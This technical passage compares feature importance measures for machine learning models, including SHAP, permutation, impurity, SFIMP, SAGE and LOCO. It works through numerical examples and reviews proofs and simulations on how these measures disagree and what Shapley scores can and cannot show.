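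Impurity importance is also a covariance. As a case moves down a tree, the average label changes at each split, and each change is credited to the feature used for that split. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, describes Li and colleagues' result that, with variance as the impurity, a feature's importance is the covariance between its credits and the labels on the training rows. Gini impurity doubles this value. When the tree splits on x1 first, x1's credit is −0.30 or 0.30, the covariance is 0.09, and the Gini importance is 0.18.

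| Score | Contribution it uses | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Average over all arrival orders | Average size, ignoring labels |
| Permutation importance, Brier score | Joining last | Twice the covariance with labels |
| Impurity importance, Gini | In the tree's own split order | Twice the covariance with training labels |

In an additive model with independent features, the order in which features are added makes no difference, so the scores are close. They can differ when that order matters or when the prediction disagrees with the label. They can also differ when features are correlated or when the loss ignores small changes, two cases the table doesn't cover.

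### A feature that the label ignores

If we add 0.1(2x3 − 1) to the running classifier's prediction, where x3 is a fair coin flip independent of the label and the other features, every prediction moves up or down by 0.1. The attribution of x3 is always 0.1 or −0.1, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.10, the same as that of x2, which does help predict the label.

The permutation importance of x3 on held-out data is 2 Cov(y, g₃), which is zero. But including x3 makes the model worse, raising its Brier score from 0.145 to 0.155. Shuffling can't reveal this because it replaces the coin tosses in x3 with others that are equally unrelated to y.

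Both scores are correct for this classifier. If x3 raised a person's predicted risk from 0.6 to 0.7, the explanation given to that person should mention x3, even though whoever decides which measurements to collect next year should drop it.

Fisher and colleagues describe a case in which using a feature makes a model's predictions worse. Suppose a programming error makes the example classifier treat x2 = 0 as 1 and x2 = 1 as 0. The mean absolute SHAP of x2 is still 0.10, but its permutation importance changes from 0.025 to −0.025, because shuffling x2 now improves the predictions. Fisher and colleagues point out that there will often be another model that ignores the feature and predicts better.

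Impurity importance usually agrees with SHAP about features like x3, because it credits splits that fit noise in the training labels. Loecher trained a random forest to predict which Titanic passengers survived and included the passenger's ID number among the features. Impurity importance and mean absolute SHAP both credited the ID, while permutation importance on out-of-bag rows did not. Loecher then multiplied each SHAP value by the case's label before averaging. On the out-of-bag rows, this removed the ID's credit, which is consistent with mean absolute SHAP crediting the ID because it doesn't use the labels.

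### Changes that stay on one side of the threshold

As we saw with the running classifier, accuracy doesn't change when a predicted probability changes without crossing the threshold. In the additive classifier with probabilities 0.05 + 0.5x1 + 0.4x2, the mean absolute SHAP value of x2 is four fifths that of x1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the permutation importance of x2 for accuracy is zero.

A feature can also have a low mean absolute SHAP value but a high permutation importance. Suppose an underconfident model outputs 0.49 when a feature is 0 and 0.51 when it is 1, while the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The feature's mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.01, but shuffling it cuts accuracy from 0.90 to 0.50.

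In both cases, the SHAP values explain the predicted probability, while permutation importance measures the effect on the accuracy of the predicted label. Computing SHAP values for the hard label, or permutation importance with the Brier score, would remove this source of disagreement. An analyst who finds that SHAP and accuracy-based permutation importance rank features differently should check for this mismatch first.

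### Interactions

An exclusive-or rule shows how much the scores can differ when features predict the label only in combination. Let x1 and x2 be fair coins, and let the probability of label 1 be 0.9 if they differ and 0.1 if they match. Knowing only one coin's value leaves the probability of label 1 at 0.5.

Shapley values split the joint effect equally between the two features. When the coins differ, the prediction is 0.4 above average and each feature gets 0.2. When they match, each gets −0.2. Permutation importance instead attributes the whole interaction to each feature.

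Neither possible first split improves a greedy tree's fit. If the tree requires a gain in order to split, it stops at the root, predicts 0.5 for every input, and gives both features zero importance. If it splits anyway, the feature it uses second gets all the importance.

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Permutation importance, accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance, Brier score | 0.32 | 0.32 |
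| Impurity importance, split on x1 first | 0 | 0.32 |
| Impurity importance, split on x2 first | 0.32 | 0 |

Shuffling both coins together raises the Brier score by 0.32, the same as shuffling either one alone, so the separate permutation scores add up to twice the joint effect.

On real data, the first split depends on chance. If the data also include 18 irrelevant features, all 20 have a true gain of zero at the root, and the tree splits on whichever best fits the noise in the training labels. Scornet found a similar problem in a model that multiplies its features together, where impurity importance was not well defined for a single tree and only an average over many trees gave a consistent value.

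### Correlated features

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, studied how correlation affects permutation importance when a numerical outcome follows an additive model. They showed that a well-specified model gives feature j an importance of 2 Var(gⱼ), where gⱼ is the feature's term in the additive model, whether or not the features are correlated. For normally distributed variables, this equals twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, so correlation affects the score only by changing the coefficient.

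Suppose all variables have variance 1, and two features have correlation c with each other and τ with the outcome. Each feature's coefficient is τ/(1 + c), so its permutation importance is 2(τ/(1 + c))². If τ is 0.6, this importance is 0.72 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.22 when c is 0.8. Add a third feature that is independent of the pair and has correlation 0.4 with the outcome. Its importance is 0.32 in both cases, so it ranks below the other two features when they are uncorrelated and above them when c is 0.8.

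The table compares several scores when c is 0.8. The measures of performance are shares of the outcome's variance:

| Score | Each of the correlated pair | Independent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Shapley share of variance explained | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Coefficient | 0.33 | 0.40 |
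| Permutation importance | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Dropping and refitting | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The coefficients, marginal SHAP values and permutation importances must agree in a well-specified linear model, and here they all rank the independent feature first. But each feature in the pair would predict the outcome better on its own than the independent feature would, and removing both would lose 0.40 of the variance explained. The independent feature therefore does not carry the most information, despite the agreement.

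*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes leaving out the features correlated with a given feature when computing its permutation importance. If the analyst drops one of the pair here and refits, the other's coefficient rises to 0.6 and its permutation importance to 0.72, but that score describes the refitted model rather than the original.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compared LOCO, the drop-and-refit score, with Shapley values for predictive performance. LOCO measures how much a feature adds to performance when the model already has all the others, while the Shapley value averages this contribution over every subset of the others. Some earlier researchers had recommended Shapley values for handling correlated features, because Shapley values share credit among them when LOCO gives each almost none.

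Verdinelli and Wasserman weren't convinced, and their main examples use features that are perfect copies. A version with numbers takes ten identical features with variance 1 and an outcome that equals their common value plus noise. Model A puts a coefficient of 1 on the first feature and ignores the rest. Model B ignores the first and puts 1/9 on each of the others. The two models make the same prediction for every row that can occur, but the first feature's scores are:

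| Score of the first feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| Dropping and refitting | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share of variance explained | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If model A is how the world works, LOCO and the Shapley value both make an essential feature look unimportant. If model B is, the Shapley value credits a feature that has no effect on the outcome. (The paper gives the Shapley value in the second case as γ²d², for d other features with coefficient γ. Its own general formula also divides by d + 1, which is how model B gets 0.1.)

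However, models A and B could not be distinguished with any amount of data. The bottom two rows are the same for both models because they depend only on the data, while the top two differ because they depend on the model. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that the correct answer is a matter of opinion, but they would rather say that the feature's importance can't be estimated than report a small number.

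They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For the correlated pair, 0.04 divided by 0.36 is 0.11, the square of the coefficient. In a linear model, this restores the ranking by coefficients. Removing the influence of correlation from nonlinear models too would require predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur, a trade-off they call "a Faustian bargain".

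They also question the axioms behind Shapley values. Most subsets of features make poor models, so it isn't obvious why a feature's score should depend on them. A Shapley value of 7.2 has no plain meaning, whereas a LOCO score is how much the prediction error grows without the feature.

However, *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that LOCO scores don't add up to the model's total performance when features depend on one another. In the example with three features, the scores add up to 0.24, while the model explains 0.56 of the variance. Dropping both features that score 0.04 would lower the explained variance by 0.40, five times the sum of their scores.

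### Shapley's rule applied to performance

Mean absolute SHAP averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added, and it ignores labels. Permutation importance uses labels and considers only the case where the feature is added last. Two other measures differ from mean absolute SHAP only in using labels, because they divide the model's performance among the features instead of its prediction.

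Casalicchio and colleagues called their measure Shapley feature importance, or SFIMP. A coalition's value is the reduction in loss when its features keep their true values and the others are shuffled. In the running classifier, the Brier score is 0.350 with both features shuffled, 0.170 with only x1 intact, 0.330 with only x2 intact, and 0.145 with both intact. Restoring x1 therefore reduces the loss by 0.180 if it is restored first and 0.185 if it is restored second, so its SFIMP is the average, 0.1825. For x2, the reductions are 0.020 and 0.025, which average 0.0225. Ordinary permutation importance uses only the second reduction for each feature, 0.185 for x1 and 0.025 for x2.

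Casalicchio and colleagues compared permutation importance with SFIMP, their Shapley-based measure, on a simulated outcome equal to x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 plus noise. The features were independent and normally distributed, and each of the four terms contributed the same variance. Permutation importance counts the full interaction toward both x1 and x2, so each should score twice as high as x3. SFIMP splits the interaction equally between them, so each should score 1.5 times as high as x3. Over 500 test sets, the median ratios were close to these values for the models able to learn the interaction. A linear model without an interaction term gave all three features equal scores under both methods.

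*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). SAGE averages the model's predictions over the unknown features and then computes the loss, while SFIMP computes the loss for each shuffled prediction and then averages. With squared error, the SAGE values in the running classifier are 0.09125 and 0.01125, half the SFIMP values, because replacing a feature with an average adds half as much loss as replacing it with a random value.

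SFIMP and SAGE differ on the useless coin x3. Its SFIMP is zero, like its permutation importance, but its SAGE value is −0.01 because averaging x3 away improves the Brier score by 0.01. SAGE therefore detects a feature that adds noise to the predictions, which shuffling cannot do.

A feature's SAGE score is also the average of its SHAP values across cases when SHAP explains each case's loss instead of its prediction. Computing the scores directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining the cases one by one. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional values but estimate it with marginal ones, which they say makes the scores reflect the information in each feature less and the workings of the model more.

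Covert and colleagues compare performance-based scores by the coalitions of features each one uses. Permutation importance and LOCO use coalitions that lack at most one feature, while scores based on single-feature models use coalitions with at most one. SAGE uses coalitions of every size. The comparison leaves out mean absolute SHAP because Covert and colleagues don't count it as a measure of performance.

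### When a forest's scores are Shapley values

Averaging the impurity importances over the two split orders in the running classifier gives 0.1825 for x1 and 0.0225 for x2, which are exactly the SFIMP values. They match because impurity importances are Shapley values for a certain kind of forest, as Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) proved in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*.

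The result requires the forest to choose the feature for each split at random, without comparing gains. The features must be categorical, with one branch per category, and the trees must be fully grown. The result holds in the limit of infinitely many trees and infinite data. If the trees use entropy as the impurity measure, a coalition's value is its mutual information with the label, which is how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the label.

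The proof uses the fact that every path from the root to a leaf in such a tree tests the features in a random order. The average gain from splitting on a feature is the information it adds to the features already tested on that path, so averaging over trees is the same as averaging over Shapley's arrival orders. The argument also works with Gini impurity, which gives each feature in the exclusive-or rule an importance of 0.16, half its permutation importance.

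SAGE also leads to the same formula. With conditional values, log loss and a classifier that outputs the true probabilities, its coalition values are mutual information too. A forest's built-in scores and a model-agnostic Shapley method can therefore estimate the same quantity, in which case their agreement shows little more than that both estimates worked.

Ordinary random forests don't meet the conditions, because they compare several candidate features at each node and split on the best. For the running classifier, a forest that always compares both features splits on x1 first, and its importances are 0.18 and 0.025. The scores still add up to the total information, and a feature with no information in any context still gets zero. But Sutera and colleagues show that two features with the same value in every coalition may get different scores, and that a feature's score can fall when the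 feature becomes more informative.

Their example of the latter has two binary features and two different labels. In the first problem, the probabilities of label 1 for inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. In the second, they are 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The information that x1 provides, in bits, is greater in the first problem whether or not x2 is known:

| Information from x1 | First problem | Second problem |
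|---|---|---|
| x2 unknown | 0.091 | 0.002 |
| x2 known | 0.269 | 0.243 |
| Shapley value | 0.180 | 0.123 |
| Importance in a greedy tree | 0.091 | 0.243 |

The greedy tree splits on x1 first in the first problem, but only after splitting on another feature in the second. x1's importance nearly triples in the second problem, even though x1 is less informative there, because its importance now includes the credit for the interaction.

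Sutera and colleagues then compared the scores on a classic artificial problem, recognising a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display. They grew forests of 1,000 trees and varied the number of candidate features at each split. With one random candidate, impurity importance and SAGE gave very similar scores, as the theory predicts. As the number of candidates grew, two segments gained importance at the expense of the others on impurity importance, SAGE and mean absolute SHAP. Each segment still carried the same information about the digit, so the shift in all three scores reflected a change in how the forest chose its splits.

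## What has been proved about the meaning of a Shapley score

Two importance scores can agree and still not provide the information a reader needs. A rejected loan applicant may want to know which facts settled the decision, or what to change before applying again. An analyst may want to know which columns a model does not need. Since 2020, researchers have proved several results about whether Shapley scores provide such information. Most are negative, though some apply to fewer models than the papers' titles suggest.

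### Mathematical objections

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues separated mathematical objections from objections about what people need from an explanation. The mathematical objections start with the choice between marginal and conditional values, each of which has a weakness that the other avoids.

Conditional values depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. In the two-feature example, adding a copy of x1 that the model ignores split the credit between x1 and the copy. It also lowered their combined total from 0.325 to 0.317, and x2 gained the difference. Two auditors of the same model could therefore report different values for a sensitive feature if only one of them included a perfect proxy for it.

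Marginal values depend on the model's outputs for impossible rows, a weakness that Frye and colleagues exposed. If one column is the product of two others, nearly every mixed row is impossible. *RelShap* (2026) tested the effect on a model that used a person's age and life stage, adding a term that changed the output only for impossible combinations. As the term grew, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first more often, although the model's predictions for possible combinations stayed the same. Conditional values changed less, but the estimated distribution still let impossible combinations into 4.8% of coalitions.

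Another objection applies even when the features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies two features that each average zero, and the input is (10, 0.1). The prediction is 1, and each feature gets 0.5. The split is equal for every input, because knowing only one feature leaves the expected prediction at zero. Kumar and colleagues trace this to the additivity axiom, which suits models that add up their features but has little intuitive meaning for others.

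The usual reply is that Shapley values measure average contributions, as Naudot and colleagues define them. The equal split is the right division of credit, because neither feature produces anything without the other, but it doesn't show which feature would change the prediction more. Raising the second feature by 0.1 doubles the prediction, while raising the first by 0.1 adds 1%.

### What people want from an explanation

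The human-centred objections concern three uses of an explanation: understanding a decision, getting a different decision next time, and judging whether the model is acceptable.

People usually explain an event by contrasting it with what they expected instead. Shapley values contrast a prediction with the average prediction, which the model may never output. In the two-feature example, no input gets the average prediction of 0.45.

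People also pick out some causes of an event rather than listing them all. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only if it is kept at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people tend to name the temperature as the cause of its long wings, because neither mutation was necessary. If a coalition is worth 1 when it guarantees long wings and 0 otherwise, the payoffs are the same as in the glove game, so the temperature gets two thirds of the credit and each mutation gets a sixth. This ranking matches people's tendency to name the temperature. Kumar and colleagues, however, object to splitting the credit at all.

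A Shapley value can mislead someone who wants a better score, because a positive value for a feature does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score. Suppose a model scores people by 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. But 2 is the maximum score, so any change in x would lower it.

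The evidence on how people judge models with these scores comes from user studies, not proofs. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another study they cite, managers declared a model useful because its top features matched their intuitions. When other features didn't match, a data scientist reminded them that models don't process data the way humans do. These findings could apply to any table of feature importances, including permutation scores.

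### Features that a prediction never needs

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

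An irrelevant feature is also never needed to change the prediction. If changing a group of features that includes it flips the class, changing only the other features in the group can flip it too.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a classifier with four yes-or-no features in which the top-scoring feature, x4, is irrelevant. The output is 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0 because x1, x2 and x3 are all 1. Fixing those three features guarantees this output whatever x4 is, and no set that leaves out any of them does. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x1, x2, x3}, and x4 is irrelevant because it isn't in that set.

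To find the Shapley value of x4, assume that all sixteen inputs are equally likely:

| Known among x1, x2, x3 | Average output, x4 unknown | Average output, x4 = 1 known | Contribution of x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x4 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 0.172. The other three features get −0.120 each, so x4 has the largest score in absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

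A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. One example is a classifier that outputs x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. At (1, 1, 1), fixing x1 and x2 guarantees the output, but fixing either alone does not, so x1 is relevant. Its Shapley value is still zero, because fixing x1 raises the average output when only x2 is already fixed and lowers it by the same amount when only x3 is.

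Here too, the score of 0.172 is correct as an average contribution. An x4 of 0 would have forced the output to be 0, so learning that x4 is 1 doubles the chance that the output is 1 until the other three features are known. The score is wrong only if the reader takes it to mean that x4 helped settle the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva have a point that the literature invites this reading, since Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. The null player axiom guarantees zero only to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, and x4 adds something to most of them.

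### How common the mismatches are

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible classifiers with four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The problem is less common for a single prediction, occurring in about 10% of the just over a million combinations of classifier and input. Their second paper proves that classifiers with this fault exist for any number of features from four up, but it doesn't establish how often a learning algorithm would produce one.

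They also trained decision trees on six public datasets and checked every possible input. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and on 31% of all 3,200 inputs. The datasets are artificial, with six to ten yes-or-no features and labels that follow logical rules such as parity. The calculation also used the predicted label rather than its probability and treated all inputs as equally likely. The rate could be quite different for a boosted model that predicts probabilities from hospital records, and the experiments don't estimate it.

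### Scores that respect relevance

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, kept Shapley's formula but replaced the value function with one that gives a coalition 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. They proved that the resulting score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, only {x1, x2, x3} and the full set are sufficient, so x1, x2 and x3 each score 1/3 and x4 scores 0.

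Létoffé and colleagues proved that these corrected scores are hard to compute, in the same worst-case sense as before, even for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that any score that respects relevance is hard to compute, because it could be used to decide which features are relevant, and that is hard even for very simple classifiers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys the flaws and describes practical ways to compute the corrected scores.

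Létoffé and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on an output that is 1 if the predicted class is the same as for the case being explained and 0 otherwise. They tried it on six small decision trees with more than two classes. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. But the change doesn't help when there are only two classes. In the four-feature example it only reverses the signs, so x4 still has the largest score in absolute value.

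The full correction has two drawbacks besides computing time. It gives a value of zero to a coalition that fixes the class for 99.9% of inputs, the same as to one that fixes it for none. It also tests whether the class stays fixed whatever values the other features take, including impossible combinations, so the corrected scores keep one of the main weaknesses of marginal values.

### Predicting the effect of a change

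Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about a different question, namely what the model would do if one feature changed slightly. It covers any attribution method with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

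SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

A simple case shows why such methods can fail. Suppose two models predict the chance of a loan from income alone, incomes in the background data are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and each model's curve consists of two straight lines:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
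|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $40,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $50,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $60,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $100,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average over the background | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For an applicant who earns $50,000, completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in both models. Earning $10,000 more would raise this applicant's chance under model A and lower it under model B, so no one could tell from the attribution whether earning more would help.

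The theorem generalises this to any two ways the output might respond to a feature near its current value, such as rising and falling. For any rule that uses only the attributions to choose between them, the worst-case chance of recognising the first response and the worst-case chance of recognising the second add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

The first condition is that the feature can vary around its current value and the background data include values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any response near the case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

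Unless the reader knows more about the model, the theorem therefore rules out two common inferences: that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the output, and that the output is insensitive to a feature with a zero attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

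Restricting the class of models helps in some cases. In a linear model with known feature means, dividing a feature's marginal attribution by its value minus its mean gives the coefficient. The attribution's sign alone doesn't determine the coefficient's sign, because a below-average value of a feature with a negative coefficient also gets a positive attribution. When a feature is at its mean, its attribution is zero whatever the coefficient.

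The same failure occurs in slightly richer classes of models, such as Models A and B, which are additive with one feature and two pieces each. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the background, the attribution at x = 1 had the wrong sign for the slope in at least a quarter of the models. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features, but Shapley scores can mislead there too. Létoffé and colleagues describe a regression tree that outputs 1 at (1, 1), where x1 gets a score of 0 and x2 gets 0.25. Changing x1 there raises the output to 1.5, while changing x2 has no effect.

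Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions with one correlated group, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking correlated features.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish what happens in ordinary use, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict the direction of a feature's effect and whether that effect was large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

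The test of direction was stricter than necessary because it treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Even for a linear model, that rule can do no better than chance if half the cases are below the mean. The result is good evidence against reading SHAP values this way, as people do, but weaker evidence that the values contain no information about direction.

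Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, which for the loan applicant means running it again with an income of $60,000. Checking whether any joint shift of several features matters takes more runs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect of a 5% shift more than 90% of the time. That is about a fifth of the runs needed to compute exact Shapley values with 100 background rows.

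### Dropping features with small scores

Analysts often discard features with a low mean absolute SHAP value. With marginal SHAP values, this can be unsafe even when the mean is zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model on ring-shaped data in which one feature clearly affects the output but has an attribution of zero for every case.

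A smaller ring works the same way. Suppose the data contain only the four bold combinations, equally often, and the model makes these predictions:

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 2 | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.8 |
| x2 = 1 | **0.6** | 0.5 | **0.4** |
| x2 = 0 | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.8 |

When x2 is 1, the prediction is 0.6 or 0.4 depending on x1, so the model needs x1. For the case with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, revealing x1 first lowers the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.4, because averaging over marginal values includes the corner cells with prediction 0.2. Revealing x1 after x2 raises it from 0.5 to 0.6. The two contributions cancel, as they do in the other three cases, so the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 is zero. SHAP gives all the credit to x2, even though x2 is the same in the two cases whose predictions differ.

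Permutation importance does detect x1 here. If the labels follow the model's probabilities, shuffling x1 raises the Brier score by 0.03.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the inference becomes valid if the analyst also computes attributions for combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data. The full set, which they call the "extended support", contains every combination of the values that each feature takes separately. A feature's attribution is zero everywhere on this set if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on the feature anywhere on the set. In the example, the attributions of x1 in the corner cells are −0.2 and 0.2, which shows that the model's output depends on x1.

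In practice, the analyst shuffles every column independently, computes SHAP values on the shuffled table and averages their absolute values. For the small ring, this raises the expected score of x1 from 0 to 0.05. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that after this shuffling, a small score, not just a zero, guarantees that the feature has a small effect on predictions. The guarantee applies to Kernel SHAP's output even if it approximates the true Shapley values badly. If the original data cover every combination of feature values, a score of zero guarantees no effect even without shuffling.

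They found their ring by solving an optimisation problem, and a feature's contributions are unlikely to cancel this exactly by accident. The reply that counterexamples are rare is therefore more convincing here than for relevance. It does not help an auditor when the party being audited has a motive to hide a feature. Frye and colleagues, for example, retrained a network until its marginal attribution for sex was zero.

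However, shuffling can give a large score to a feature that affects the model's output only on impossible rows, so the feature may be kept unnecessarily. The guarantee also covers only the model being explained. Yan and Tsaftaris used a forest's attributions to choose features for a separate regression, but a feature the forest ignores may still be useful to a regression.

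## Simulations in which the right answer is known

Researchers who simulate data know which features they used to generate the labels, so they can check whether an importance ranking is right. This makes simulations a good test of how well a ranking reflects the information in the data. They don't directly test how well it explains the fitted model, which may have learned a different rule.

### Features with many categories

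Strobl and colleagues tested the importance scores of random forests on simulated tables of 120 rows with five independent features. One was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment the labels were coin tosses, so all five features should have scored the same. In the second, only the two-category feature affected the label. Where this effect was strongest, label 1 had a probability of 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other. They ran each experiment 1,000 times.

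With coin-toss labels, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and the features with many categories. When only the two-category feature affected the label, its average impurity importance was barely higher than with coin-toss labels, and the useless features still scored higher. The right answer is clear in this second case because the features are independent, so no other feature carries any information about the label, alone or in combination.

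Part of the explanation is the search for the best split. There is one way to divide two categories into two branches, seven to divide four, and 524,287 to divide 20. With so many possible splits, one will probably fit the noise in the labels well.

The tree then scores the split on the same rows it used to choose it. Suppose 120 rows have coin-toss labels and a tree separates all 20 categories of a useless feature. Each category holds about six rows, and groups that small usually contain more of one label than the other, so Gini impurity falls by 0.079 on average. Splitting on the informative feature in the strongest version lowers it by about 0.083. The two reductions are nearly equal on the training rows, although the useless feature would not help classify new cases.

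Strobl and colleagues found that randomly resampling rows was another cause. Drawing rows with replacement duplicates some and omits others, which exaggerates chance associations, especially for features with many categories.

Permutation importance did better, averaging close to zero for the useless features because it uses rows the tree hasn't seen. But the scores of the 20-category feature varied most from run to run, so that feature could still rank first in a single analysis. The table shows how often permutation importance ranked the informative feature first. The alternative forest chooses features with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, and draws rows without replacement.

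| Probability of label 1 in the two categories | Ordinary forest | Alternative forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 19% | 37% |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 41% | 73% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 93% | 99% |

For the weakest effect, the ordinary forest's ranking was no better than picking one of the five features at random, which would succeed 20% of the time.

### Scoring splits on other rows

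The obvious correction is to use rows that didn't help to choose the split. Loecher showed that several proposals of this kind belong to one family. Gini impurity uses the chance that two training rows from a node have different labels, but one member of this family compares a training row with an out-of-bag row instead. If the labels are random and both classes are equally likely, the chance that these two rows differ is one half on average, however well the split sorted the training rows, so a useless feature gets zero importance on average.

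Loecher tested the corrections on 1,000 rows with 50 independent features. The first feature had two possible values, the second had three, and so on up to 51. Five features, picked at random from the first ten, affected the label. Over 100 repetitions, Loecher measured how often a relevant feature outscored a useless one, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

| Score | Relevant feature outscores useless one |
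|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.10 |
| SHAP, each tree's training rows | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all rows | 0.66 |
| Impurity corrected by Nembrini and colleagues' method | 0.68 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag rows | 0.73 |
| Impurity from mixed pairs of rows | 0.78 |
| The same, with a small-sample adjustment | 0.92 |

The correction in the fifth row comes from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) and was designed to be almost as fast to compute as the ordinary score.

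Impurity importance ranked the features in almost the reverse of the correct order, but this was a result of the simulation's design. The relevant features had at most 11 values, while most of the irrelevant ones had more, so a measure that favors features with many values was bound to rank them badly. Impurity importance would have done better if the relevant features had been spread across all 50. SHAP and permutation importance had nearly identical results, but their rankings may still have differed, because two scores can make the same number of mistakes about different features.

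### Why SHAP inherits the bias

Loecher also repeated Strobl and colleagues' experiment with SHAP. With coin-toss labels, mean absolute SHAP, like impurity importance, was higher for the continuous feature and the features with many categories. A deep tree's prediction for a training row partly reflects that row's own label, and splits on features with many values can isolate single rows more easily. These features therefore get large attributions for labels the tree has memorised.

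Using out-of-bag rows helps, but splits on useless features still raise or lower the predictions for new rows, and mean absolute SHAP includes those changes. Multiplying each attribution by the label, as in the Titanic example, separated the informative feature from the useless ones more clearly.

SHAP's missingness property concerns features that are absent from the input, so Loecher goes too far in calling the credit for useless features a violation of it. These forests did use the useless features. In the strongest version of Strobl and colleagues' experiment, even the best possible classifier would be wrong in 30% of cases, while the ordinary forest was wrong in 40% and the alternative forest in 34%. Noise had changed the ordinary forest's predictions, so an attribution that credits the useless features describes that forest correctly and is wrong only for a reader who wants to learn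 about the labels.

The problem grows with tree depth. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found this for SHAP in simulations. It also proved an upper bound on the bias of impurity importance, and this bound shrinks as the minimum leaf size increases. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a newer remedy that shrinks a feature's SHAP values from training rows when they disagree with its values from other rows.

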